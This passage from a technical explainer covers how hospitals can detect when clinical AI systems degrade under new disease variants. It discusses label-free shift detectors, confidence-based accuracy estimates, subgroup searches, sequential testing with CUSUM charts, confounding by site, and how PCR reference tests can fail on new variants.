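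The w² in the MMD formula probably explains why a shift appeared in the moving 14-day window in April 2020 but not in the pandemic period as a whole. If unusual patients arrive in only one of 13 fortnights, pooling the whole half-year reduces their share by a factor of 13 and MMD² by a factor of 169, while having 13 times as many patients reduces the noise only about 13-fold. A short window avoids this dilution, but a change that builds up slowly may never stand out in any single fortnight.

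The detector also responded to changes unrelated to a new disease. At one hospital, doctors began to order fewer D-dimer tests, which help to rule out blood clots, and fewer BNP tests, which indicate strain on the heart. Both changes set off the detector. Subasri and colleagues then checked for harm using recorded deaths and found that the model's AUC for patients with respiratory diseases had dropped by 0.12. The detector found no shift when two hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a more sensitive version. Staff asked to report important changes would probably have listed the new troponin test and overlooked the change in ordering habits.

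The researchers also used the alarms to trigger retraining. In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, retraining the model on recent patients whenever the detector found a shift worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. The best settings were an update interval of 120 days, training data from the previous 60 days, a p-value threshold of 0.01 and 1,000 hospital stays per test. Longer training made the model lose what it had learned from earlier patients.

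How much this helped is unclear. The paper reports an AUC gain of 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic (p = 0.007), which can hardly be right. Even if the updated model had ranked every patient perfectly (an AUC of 1), the unchanged model's AUC would have been only 0.56, yet it ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 across patient groups. The figure may be a misprint, so the result supports the claim that updating helped, but not any estimate of how much. The researchers also appear to have chosen the settings using the same 18 months of data on which they measured the gain, which would make the gain look larger than a hospital could expect.

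Retraining also required labels. The detector can raise an alarm without data on who died, but the model can't learn anything new about the risk of death until those outcomes are known. The 60 days of training data were meant to allow for that delay. In the first weeks of an outbreak, such a system would detect a change but have few outcomes to retrain on.

### Estimating accuracy from the system's own confidence

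A shift detector gives a p-value, but a hospital would rather know how many answers are wrong. Several methods are meant to estimate this from the system's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. If the confidence is right on average, its mean equals the accuracy. Four answers with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75 would then have an expected accuracy of 85%.

However, *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026) notes that medical imaging models are often overconfident even when they are incorrect. Developers usually correct the confidence using earlier patients whose diagnoses are known. In temperature scaling, the developer divides the network's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the system less confident, and the developer chooses T so that average confidence matches the accuracy on those patients.

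*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proposes a different correction, average thresholded confidence. Suppose a system was right about 85% of earlier patients. The method finds the confidence level that 85% of those patients exceed, which might be 0.7. If only 75% of next month's patients exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. In tests on standard image collections, where the changes included new subgroups within known classes, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

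In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) improve these corrections by fitting a separate one for each class. A network trained on many examples of one diagnosis and few of another tends to be too confident about the common one and not confident enough about the rare one. A single correction for all classes can fix the average and leave both errors in place. Li and colleagues tested the class-specific corrections on 197 shifted image sets. Most were everyday photographs with artificial distortions, and seven were collections of skin-lesion images from institutions that had not supplied the training data.

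These are the average differences between estimated and true performance, in percentage points, over all the methods they compared:

| | One correction for all classes | Separate correction for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Sensitivity | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| AUC | 9.2 | 6.0 |

The best single method was off by only 2.9 points when estimating accuracy. But a new variant mainly puts sensitivity at risk, and a 15-point error in estimating sensitivity is too large for most hospital decisions. With an error that size, an infection screener with an estimated sensitivity of 80% could easily have a true sensitivity of 65%.

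In an experiment that more closely resembles an outbreak, Li and colleagues tested a photograph classifier on images from only the two classes that had been rarest in its training data, as if a formerly rare diagnosis had suddenly become the only one. The average error in estimated accuracy was 27.0 points with a single correction and still 21.7 points with a separate correction for each class. Separate corrections also can't help with a new variant of a known disease, because the variant belongs to an existing class and no older labelled cases of it exist to fit a correction to.

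### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to compare several models that all fit the old data. These models tend to agree on patients like those in the training data, but they can disagree on unfamiliar ones. A rise in disagreement is therefore a sign that some of the models are wrong, perhaps including the one in use.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, turned this into a monitor called D3M. The last layer of their network produces a range of plausible scores for each patient instead of a single score. The monitor samples from that range to create many alternative sets of answers, measures how often each set differs from the system's own answers, and keeps the highest disagreement rate. It has already run the same procedure on many samples of familiar patients, and it raises an alarm if the new rate is higher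 than, say, 90% of the earlier rates. The hospital doesn't need to keep the training data, which may be subject to privacy rules.

The researchers tested D3M on samples of 10 to 50 cases from data on which the model was known to be less accurate. The table gives the share of tests in which each method raised an alarm. The heart-disease records and the lymph-node slides, which pathologists examine for cancer, came from different hospitals than the training data. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, needs the training data and further training at each check.

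| | Heart disease, 10 patients | Heart disease, 50 patients | Lymph nodes, 10 images | Lymph nodes, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 13% | 46% | 16% | 87% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9% | 27% | 42% | 69% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 89% | 99% |

Both disagreement methods did better than the two shift detectors on these data, and their advantage was largest in the smallest samples of slides. But D3M's 69% for heart disease is an average over ten runs. The runs varied so widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points, that a hospital could have installed a version that worked well or one that missed most failures. Another method, which trains a classifier to tell old patients from new ones, reached 98% on the same 50 heart patients.

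In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on hospital records, D3M's advantage over other methods was in ignoring harmless changes. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then followed it in half-year steps. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms, while the other methods raised more. When they instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added more and more patients outside that age range, performance fell clearly, and every method detected the drop.

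Disagreement can also help to choose between systems. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models for a new hospital without using its labels. In the best case, the rank correlation with the models' true performance was 0.943, which means only one pair of neighbours in the ranking was swapped. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best model is good enough to use, and all six could fail on the same new variant.

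### What no label-free monitor can detect

Suppose a system gives each of 100 patients a 0.9 probability of having an infection and flags them all. A method that relies on confidence estimates that 90 of the 100 answers are correct, which is about right if the system is still calibrated. Now suppose a new virus causes the same symptoms and test results, and only 60 of the 100 patients have the original infection. The inputs and scores are the same as before, so the method still estimates 90 correct answers when there are only 60.

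No cleverer method can avoid this. Call the first situation A and the second B. A label-free monitor receives only the inputs and the outputs. Since the software has not changed, the outputs follow entirely from the inputs, and the inputs have the same distribution in A and B. Whatever calculation the monitor performs, its results therefore have the same distribution too:

P(alarm in B) = P(alarm in A).

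Under pure concept shift, a monitor that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong also raises an alarm 5% of the time when 40 of 100 answers are wrong. More patients, a better kernel or a larger set of disagreeing models would not change this.

Garg and Lipton prove a more general result, that identifying a system's accuracy from unlabelled data is as hard as identifying the best possible system for those data. It is at least as hard because anyone who could work out the accuracy of every classifier on the new patients without labels could pick the most accurate one, and so learn to diagnose the new disease without a single confirmed case. Every such estimate of accuracy therefore depends on an assumption about how the data have changed. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) surveys the assumptions in use, such as that each diagnosis stays about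 as frequent as it was, or that certain groups of inputs are independent once the diagnosis is known. An outbreak can violate either assumption.

Real variants usually change the inputs at least slightly. Omicron changed which symptoms people reported and how their scans looked, and a detector with data from enough patients would have detected the change. But an alarm doesn't show what caused the change. In the made-up hospital's second winter, the system flagged 22 patients, 16 of the 20 with pneumonia and six of the 80 without it. It would also have flagged about 22 if only 15 patients had had pneumonia and sensitivity and specificity had both stayed at 90%. The hospital would need to act urgently if the system were missing a variant, but not if pneumonia had just become less common.

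Without known outcomes, the change is hardest to detect in risk scores, because their inputs may contain no information about how deadly a variant is. Monitoring for disagreement between models also fails when a new variant leaves the lungs looking clear on X-rays. Every model has learned that a clear X-ray means no pneumonia, so they all give the same wrong answer.

### Detect the shift first or test for harm?

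Researchers disagree about how much to rely on label-free alarms. Subasri and colleagues argue that it is impractical to wait for a measured drop in performance before updating a model, because outcomes such as death are hard to obtain in time. Kore and colleagues accept that hospitals must measure performance, but they list situations where that isn't enough. Labels may be slow or expensive to obtain. If software extracts them from reports, the same change in patients that affects the AI system may also affect that software. A hospital may also label a fixed sample that no longer resembles its patients.

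Regular accuracy checks can miss a decline if the sample no longer matches the hospital's patients. Suppose a system is right for 95% of men and 70% of women in a hospital where 90% of patients are men. Its accuracy is 92.5%, and a monthly check of 90 men and ten women gives the correct figure. If the proportions reverse, accuracy falls to 72.5%, but a hospital that keeps checking 90 men and ten women will still measure 92.5%. A detector that needs no labels would reveal that the sample is out of date.

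Some evidence links shifts in the data to changes in model performance. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. They trained a separate set of models to predict mortality on each year's data and tested them on all the other years. The years fell into two groups when sorted by their data and two when sorted by model performance, and the groupings were significantly associated. The years divided at the switch to a new version of the international disease codes, after which the models performed worse.

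This evidence is weaker than it seems. The comparison rests on 12 years and one major break, so anything else that changed at about the same time would also have been associated with performance. One part of the analysis used the patients' outcomes, which a label-free monitor would not have. A switch of coding system is also abrupt, complete and known to the hospital in advance, unlike the gradual spread of a variant.

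The opposing argument is that many shifts do no harm. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis, points out that tests on single inputs are independent of the model's performance, so they can raise an alarm over a change that doesn't affect accuracy, such as one in an input the model hardly uses. Larger samples make this worse, because with enough patients almost any trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

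Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to treat the two questions as separate tests with known error rates. The test for a shift asks whether the data have the same distribution before and after deployment. The test for harm compares a performance measure M, such as accuracy, with its earlier value:

- H₀: M(before) − M(after) ≤ τ
- H₁: M(before) − M(after) > τ

τ is the largest loss in performance that the hospital considers medically tolerable. The monitor raises an alarm only if the labelled cases would be unlikely if H₀ were true. A variant of the test compares current performance with a fixed minimum instead of the earlier value.

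A margin keeps the test from flagging trivial losses, but the test then needs more labels. Suppose the earlier accuracy was 90% and the margin τ is five points. If a hospital labels 100 recent cases and finds 80 correct answers, it can't conclude at the usual 5% level that accuracy has fallen below 85%, because chance could easily account for the result. If it labels 200 cases and finds 160 correct, the observed accuracy is still 80%, but the hospital now has enough labels to conclude that accuracy has fallen below 85%.

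The two sides partly agree. Dolin and colleagues also begin with a shift test and recommend the MMD as one option for it. They acknowledge that the test for covariate shift assumes p(y|x) has not changed, which nobody can verify without labels, and that detecting concept drift requires labels too. But they reject treating a shift as proof of harm, or the absence of one as proof of safety. Their framework covers only predictive systems, not language models, whose problems include made-up facts.

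How much earlier a label-free alarm can come depends on the system. For the Toronto mortality score, an alarm based on inputs could come at most about two weeks before one based on deaths. That is useful in a fast-growing outbreak, but outcomes are still worth monitoring, since the hospital learns them anyway. For a system that screens for an infection, the correct diagnosis stays unknown unless someone orders a reference test. The label-free alarm may then be the only automatic warning, and a hospital that wants to know whether the system is misdiagnosing patients has to start giving some of them the reference test.

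## How can a monitor find the patients in whom the errors are concentrated?

Once a hospital has labels for enough patients, a monitor can compare the system's error rate across many groups. A new variant can barely change the average error rate yet noticeably raise the rate among the patients who have it. Suppose a regional system screens 1,000 infected patients a week, 50 of them with a new variant, and a reference test later confirms every infection. The system detects 90% of infections with older variants and 60% of infections with the new one.

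| | Infected patients | Misses expected at 10% | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older variants | 950 | 95 | 95 |
| New variant | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 115 |

Overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 88.5%. With 1,000 patients, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is about 0.95 percentage points, so the drop is about 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a drop that large in about one week in 18. But if the system still missed only 10% of infections with the new variant, the probability of 20 or more misses among 50 patients would be about 1 in 40 million.

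Hospitals rarely know at first which patients have a new variant, so the monitor has to search groups defined by features they do record. Suppose 40 of the 50 patients with the new variant have a sore throat without a cough, and so do 60 patients with older variants. In this group of 100, the system misses 22 infections instead of the expected 10, an excess of four standard errors. If the same 40 patients are in a group of 400, the system misses 52 instead of 40, an excess of only two standard errors. The search works best when some recorded feature, or combination of features, is shared by most patients with the new variant and few others.

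### Searching combinations of recorded features

Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, used records of 60,998 stays at five Johns Hopkins hospitals to examine a system that predicted which patients outside intensive care would deteriorate. The system's overall AUC was 0.986. Their method, AFISP, searches combinations of 91 features and estimates the system's average error for patients with each combination. It then takes the patients with the largest expected error, here about a tenth of the total, and looks for short rules that describe them.

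AFISP found 13 groups in which the AUC was below 0.944, the level a simpler model reached on all patients. The lowest AUC, 0.81, was among 562 patients with both anaemia and nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by two or more features, though some added little to simpler ones. For example, one group consisted of 1,137 patients with acute respiratory failure, and another of the 1,095 of them who did not have bronchitis. A search of all 34,716 groups defined by one or two features flagged 748, including AFISP's 13, so AFISP's main benefit is a shorter list for someone to check.

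A low AUC within a group does not always mean that the system handles those patients badly. The AUC for patients with sepsis and acute respiratory failure compares them only with one another. Nearly all of them are seriously ill, so ranking them is harder than telling them apart from patients with minor problems. A monitor looking for a new variant should therefore compare each group's results with its own earlier results.

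When a system outputs risk scores, a monitor needs to check for wrong probabilities as well as wrong rankings. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) describes a test that trains a second model to predict where the system's risks are too high or too low. The test sorts patients by predicted error and adds up their actual errors in that order. If the risks are wrong for one group, the sum rises as that group's patients are added and then levels off. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) applies the test to skin-cancer software and measures which features contribute most to the result.

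### Grouping images and free text

A new presentation of a disease may be visible only in the image. Clustering software can group similar images without labels or patient records. It compares a neural network's internal representation of each image, which is a list of numbers like the autoencoder's. The hospital then needs labels only to measure the error rate in each group.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried this on a system that looks for an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They clustered 22,281 test images using the system's output scores and the internal representation from a general-purpose image model. Accuracy in the 15 resulting groups ranged from 61% to 92%. In groups defined by recorded features such as age, sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, it ranged from 80% to 94%.

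The method produces part of this wider range. The 61% comes from a group of images with high output scores. The system flagged nearly all of them, so its sensitivity in that group was 98%, its specificity was 2%, and its accuracy was close to the share of patients who had an enlarged heart. In groups with low scores, the system flags few images, so sensitivity is low. The high-score group was the only one whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other images.

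The clustering found features that nobody had specified in advance. When the researchers added two kinds of artificial mark to the images, it separated all four combinations. In the real images, it found a group with many pacemakers on which the model performed poorly. Other groups remained unexplained. The model's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in another, though both contained many tubes and other support devices, and the 39% figure is very uncertain. The researchers defined the groups on one set of images and then assigned new images to them. If a hospital defined its groups on images from before a variant arrived, every new presentation would go into an old group, so the hospital would need to repeat the clustering on recent images.

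Free-text notes can contain complaints for which the hospital has no code. Nobles, Lall and colleagues (2022), in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*, built a method called MUSES for the short notes that triage nurses write in emergency departments. From older notes, it learns 25 common topics, sets of words that tend to occur together, such as "vomiting" and "nausea". It then learns 25 new topics from recent notes, making them as different as possible from the old topics. For each new topic, it looks for an unusually large number of patients of a particular age range or sex who arrived within one to three hours of each other, at one hospital or across all of them.

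In a test on more than 28 million visits in New York City, health-department staff judged 320 of the 500 highest-scoring clusters from MUSES meaningful, compared with 246 of 500 from a method that counted keywords. The staff did not know which method had produced each cluster. Many of the meaningful clusters, such as those from car accidents, were of no use to them. In a second experiment, a version of MUSES that learned from their feedback found 49 highly relevant clusters, while the original found 32.

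A later test on the first COVID-19 wave gave less encouraging evidence that MUSES can provide early warning. At least 30 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters between March and June 2020 involved COVID-19, but the first clear one dates from 18 March, more than two weeks after the city's first confirmed case. Ten of the clusters included the name of the disease or virus, so staff already knew about it. Nobles and colleagues also warn that MUSES can assign patients with common symptoms to an old topic and miss a small outbreak. Omicron's sore throats and runny noses could have caused this problem.

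MUSES does not check a clinical AI system's answers, so a hospital would have to give the patients in a cluster a reference test and compare the results with the system's outputs. But a cluster can help the hospital choose whom to test before anyone has labels.

### SHIFT: where the loss occurred and what explains it

The feature and image searches find groups in which a system performs badly, even if it always has. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests for groups in which performance has worsened. Its method, SHIFT, compares labelled patients from two settings, such as two hospitals or the periods before and after a variant arrives. The user first chooses the smallest group worth finding, ε, and the largest tolerable rise in the error rate, τ.

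SHIFT divides the rise in any group into two parts. Let Z_old(x) and Z_new(x) be the error rates for patients with features x in the old and new settings. Then

rise in error rate = [average Z_old among new patients − average Z_old among old patients] + [average of Z_new − Z_old among new patients].

The first part comes from changed inputs, and the second from changed outcomes for the same inputs. In this invented example, the group is patients over 65:

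| | Share before | Error rate before | Share after | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear X-ray | 20% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Hazy X-ray | 80% | 5% | 50% | 5% |

The group's error rate rises from 10% to 22.5%. If only the mix of X-rays had changed, it would have risen to 17.5%. Changed inputs therefore account for 7.5 percentage points of the rise, and changed outcomes account for the other 5.

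In its first stage, SHIFT tests each part separately. The null hypothesis is that no group of at least size ε has a rise above τ. There are too many possible groups to test them all, so SHIFT splits the data. It uses one portion to estimate error rates and pick a suspicious group, such as all patients whose estimated rise exceeds τ. It then tests that group on the remaining patients, who weren't used to choose it, so the search cannot make the result look stronger than it is.

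If the first stage finds a loss, the second stage looks for variables that could explain it. For each variable or small set of variables, SHIFT estimates how much the error rates would have changed if only those variables had shifted. It then tests whether the error rate in any group rose by more than this estimate plus τ. If the test finds no such group, the variable or set goes on a list of possible explanations. A variable can therefore get on the list because there were too few patients to rule it out, so someone still has to check each one.

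In simulations with 8,000 patients from each setting, SHIFT detected a harmful change in outcomes in 56% of runs and a harmful change in inputs in 94%. The MMD, which many label-free monitors use, detected them in 6% and 46% of runs. SHIFT averages the loss within the affected group, so other patients do not dilute it. But SHIFT was less good at identifying exactly which patients were in that group, with accuracies of 74% for changed outcomes and 42% for changed inputs.

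The study's one experiment on hospital patients used a model that predicts unplanned readmission. Singh and colleagues trained it at an academic hospital and applied it to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the second hospital's patients. For both parts of the loss, SHIFT ranked the number of emergency visits as the leading explanation. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records in different ways. After they corrected the difference, changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any group.

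A second experiment used census data to predict who had public health insurance. Updating the model only for the affected group and the variables SHIFT had identified gave an AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining it on all the data, but the confidence intervals overlap.

The readmission result is a good example of an easy repair that an average would not have revealed. It is weaker evidence that SHIFT could find a variant, because the affected group was so large, whereas only 5% of infected patients in the dilution example have the new variant. SHIFT also used labelled data from thousands of patients at the second hospital, and few hospitals would have that much in the first weeks of an outbreak.

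### Testing many groups every week

A monitor that tests 200 groups a week at the 5% level will raise about ten false alarms a week even if nothing has changed. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group then needs a p-value below 0.025% to trigger an alarm, and the chance of any false alarm that week is at most 5%. The 50 patients with the new variant would easily meet this threshold. The sore-throat group, with 22 misses among 100 patients, has a p-value of about 0.031% and would narrowly miss it.

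The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.025%, the second smallest with 0.05%, the third with 0.075% and so on. It flags every group up to the last one that meets its limit. If another group, such as adults under 40, also had a p-value of 0.031%, the monitor would flag both. This correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, to 5% when the tests are independent.

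The Bonferroni correction can be too strict when groups overlap, because 200 overlapping groups give fewer than 200 independent chances of a false alarm. A randomisation test takes the overlap into account. The monitor shuffles the misses among the patients, repeats the search and records the most extreme group. It does this many times, and raises an alarm only if the most extreme group in the real data is more extreme than the one recorded in 95% of the shuffles. Nobles and colleagues used randomisation testing in MUSES to allow for the number of groups it scans.

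Even when the AI really does miss more cases in the group that the search finds, the measured miss rate will usually be too high, because the search picks the group with the most misses and some of those are due to chance. Checking the same group among the following week's patients gives a fairer estimate.

None of these corrections covers monitoring that continues week after week. A 5% chance of a false alarm each week becomes a 93% chance of at least one over a year. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that this problem cannot be avoided entirely. If the average time to a false alarm is finite, a monitor will eventually raise one even when no group has changed. In that case, if a hospital reports its findings at the first alarm, all of them will be false.

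One solution is to allow more error the longer the monitoring lasts. Suppose a hospital expects to monitor for up to 100 weeks before reporting and wants a false discovery rate of at most 5%. It sets the limit at 0.05 ÷ 100 = 0.0005 per week, which also guarantees an average of at least 2,000 weeks before the first false alarm if nothing changes. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) instead proposes limiting the chance of a false alarm within a moving window of time. Hospitals may also want to add a group during monitoring, such as patients with a newly described symptom. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) shows how to control the false discovery rate when new data streams join.

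### Adding up the evidence patient by patient

A weekly test uses only that week's patients, so a moderate rise in misses can stay below its limit for a long time. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward. After each infected patient t, it updates a running score:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + W_t).

If c₀ is the usual miss rate and c_A is the higher rate that the chart should detect, then W_t is ln(c_A/c₀) for a miss and ln((1 − c_A)/(1 − c₀)) for a hit. For a rise from 10% to 40%, a miss adds ln 4 = 1.39 and a hit subtracts 0.41. The score never goes below zero, so a long run of hits cannot hide a later loss. The chart raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. Three misses in a row give 4.16, enough to pass a limit of 4. Misses mixed with hits take a little longer:

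| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Miss | Miss | Hit | Miss | Hit | Miss |
| Score | 1.39 | 2.77 | 2.37 | 3.75 | 3.35 | 4.73 |

With a limit of 4, this chart raises an alarm after about 12 infected patients on average once the miss rate rises to 40%. If the rate stays at 10%, it raises a false alarm about once every 450 infected patients, so 200 such charts, each with 50 infected patients a week, would produce about 22 false alarms a week. Raising the limit to 11 would reduce the total to roughly one a year but increase the average delay to only about 35 patients, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it.

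The chart takes longer to detect a rise in the miss rate if the group only partly matches the variant. In the sore-throat group, the miss rate is 22%, and at that rate the chart's additions and subtractions almost cancel out. A chart meant for such groups needs weights set to detect a smaller rise.

Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, set the limit by simulation. They generated 100,000 series of patients with the usual failure rate, recorded the highest score in each, and chose a limit that only a small share of the series, such as 5%, exceeded. They then simulated declines in quality at German hospitals. In small hospitals, with about seven relevant patients a year, the monitor usually raised no alarm within the year. A rare subgroup in a large hospital poses the same problem because it also has few patients.

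Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) conclude in *KAISEN* that a limit tuned on one set of patients doesn't transfer to another. They ran cumulative-sum charts on synthetic patients with 16 diseases to track differences in error rates between groups. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on the random set of patients they had generated than on the disease.

Some patients are also harder to diagnose than others. The risk-adjusted version of the chart gives each patient an expected miss rate p and tests for a rise in the odds of a miss by a factor R. A miss adds ln(R/(1 − p + Rp)), and a hit adds ln(1/(1 − p + Rp)), which is negative. A rise in the miss rate from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by 6. With R = 6, a miss adds 1.39 for a patient with an expected miss rate of 10%, but only 0.69 for one with a mild infection and an expected rate of 40%. The chart therefore won't raise an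 alarm just because more mild cases are coming in.

Without this adjustment, a change in the mix of patients alone can trigger an alarm. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tracked a system's overall sensitivity and then added more patients from groups in which sensitivity had always been low. The chart quickly detected the drop in overall sensitivity, although the system had not become worse for any group.

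### The variant, or something that arrived with it?

Even if misses are concentrated among patients with the new variant, the cause may be a site, a scanner, an age group or a week. Suppose the 1,000 patients in the dilution example came from two sites, and the second site used an old portable X-ray machine:

| | Misses, older variants | Misses, new variant |
|---|---|---|
| Main site | 72 of 900 (8%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
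| Second site | 23 of 50 (46%) | 19 of 38 (50%) |
| Both sites | 95 of 950 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The totals are the same as before, but the variant now makes almost no difference within either site. Most patients with the new variant went to the second site, where the system misses nearly half of all infections. If the system missed the new variant as often as older variants at the same site, it would miss 12 × 8% + 38 × 46% = 18.4 of the 50 infections. It actually missed 20, which is close to 18.4 and far from the five expected from the overall average.

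Comparing the variants within each site in this way is called stratification. Matching applies the same idea to individual patients. Once the hospital knows which variant each patient has, it pairs each patient who has the new variant with a patient of similar age who has an older variant and was scanned at the same site, on the same scanner and in the same week. Pairs in which the system was right about both patients or wrong about both don't show whether it is less accurate on the new variant. If it missed only the patient with the new variant in 16 pairs and only the other patient in four, the p-value would be about 1%, which would suggest that the variant, or something the matching left out, affected the system's accuracy.

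When there are many possible causes to account for, a hospital may have too few patients for exact matches. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) proposes weighting patients in the comparison population so that their mix of ages or sites resembles the subgroup's. Regression can make a similar adjustment. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's study of its own software for reviewing treatment requests, used regression to separate differences between patient groups from differences between the guidelines that applied to them. The study also treated a comparison as inconclusive if it had less than an 80% chance of detecting a meaningful difference. This rule is sensible for variants too, because finding no significant difference among 12 patients is weak evidence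 that a system is safe for them.

Adjusting for too many factors can hide a real effect. If a new variant causes more clear X-rays and the system misses infections with clear X-rays, comparing only patients with equally clear X-rays would make the variant appear to have no effect on accuracy. The hospital should adjust for factors that differ for other reasons, such as site, scanner, age and week, but not for symptoms or image findings that the variant may have changed.

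Adjustment also fails without overlap, for example when a study compares two variants that circulated in separate periods. If all 50 patients with the new variant had gone to the second site and all 950 others to the main site, adjustment could not separate the effect of the variant from that of the site. The hospital could then take a second X-ray of some patients on another machine, if the extra radiation is justified, or wait until both variants appear at the same site.

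## Where do correct labels come from when the disease is new?

To test whether a system makes more errors on a new variant, a hospital needs labels showing whether each patient has the disease and, if so, which variant caused it. It needs both labels to count the system's misses and connect them with the variant.

The two labels usually come at different times from different laboratories. A PCR test on a swab can confirm an infection within about a day. But COVID-19 tests typically can't identify the variant, according to the FDA's web page *SARS-CoV-2 Viral Mutations*. Identifying it usually takes sequencing (reading the virus's genome), which health agencies do mainly to follow the epidemic. As the Alpha variant spread in December 2020, Public Health England (PHE, 2020) noted that individuals did not routinely receive sequencing results. A hospital may therefore know that a patient had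 COVID-19 but never learn which variant it was.

A positive swab also doesn't show that the virus made the patient ill. *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2* (Shakya, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the first US patients found with BA.3.2, a heavily mutated relative of Omicron. One had entered hospital for heart treatment four days earlier. This patient's swab is the right label for a model that screens for infection, but not for one that flags pneumonia on X-rays, because an infected patient can have clear lungs.

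### When the reference test misses the variant

A PCR test copies a short stretch of the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. Small pieces of DNA, called primers and probes, have to attach to that stretch, and a mutation there can stop them from attaching. The FDA listed three PCR-type tests that it expected to miss Omicron. Two of them, Revogene and DTPM, targeted a single stretch of the N gene, where Omicron had lost nine letters of genetic code. The third, Linea, targeted two stretches, but both were in the heavily mutated S gene. The makers of Revogene and DTPM added a primer that fits Omicron. The FDA withdrew Linea's authorisation in April 2022 at its maker's request.

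When a reference test fails, monitoring can mislead a hospital about how its AI system is failing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a new variant and the test misses all of them. The AI system flags 60 of them, along with 90 of the 900 uninfected patients. The hospital would count the 60 correct flags as false alarms and the 40 misses as correct answers. Measured specificity would be 85% instead of 90%, and the hospital would not see any loss of sensitivity because no patients would be labeled as infected. If the hospital responded to the extra false alarms by raising the decision threshold, the system would miss even more infections.

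A partial failure is harder to notice. If the test and the system both tend to miss patients with little virus, the system might flag 60 of 100 infected patients, and the test might detect 55 of those 60 but only 20 of the 40 that the system misses. The system's measured sensitivity would then be 55 of 75, or 73%, when its true sensitivity is 60%.

Such failures seem to have been uncommon with COVID-19. Otwell, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Reality check*, used a computer to compare 16 PCR tests with about 1.8 million virus genomes. Three tests had mismatches that could make them miss more than half of the genomes, while the others had predicted miss rates of about 5% or less. The researchers then tried the tests in the laboratory on more than 200 synthetic pieces of mutated genome, and most still worked without a drastic loss. However, they used a lower temperature and more rounds of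 copying than the manufacturer recommends, which makes detection easier. They also used clean synthetic DNA, so a hospital laboratory could see more failures. Averages can hide problems in reference tests, as they can in AI systems. One test had a predicted miss rate of 5% overall but more than 30% for some lineages.

Rapid antigen tests, which detect the virus's proteins, are a less reliable source of labels. The FDA reports that early studies with live virus suggested reduced sensitivity to Omicron, although earlier tests on heat-treated samples had shown no such difference. Antigen tests are also less sensitive than PCR in general, so a hospital that replaced PCR with antigen tests during a wave would change how it labels cases just as the variant changed.

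The FDA advises doctors who still suspect COVID-19 after a negative result to consider a second test that detects different parts of the genome. A monitor can use such a test on a random sample of patients with negative results, plus extra patients the system flagged. If the second test repeatedly detects new-variant infections that the first test missed, the hospital should correct its labels before judging the system.

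### A failed target that became a marker

Thermo Fisher's TaqPath PCR test detects three targets, in the ORF1ab, N and S genes. In September 2020, a laboratory in Lyon sequenced two samples that had given a clear signal for ORF1ab and N but none for S. *Two-step strategy for the identification of SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern 202012/01* reports that both viruses lacked the same six letters of the S gene. The patients still tested positive because the other two targets worked. Alpha had the same deletion, so the missing signal, called S-gene target failure, could reveal a probable Alpha infection as soon as the PCR result was ready.

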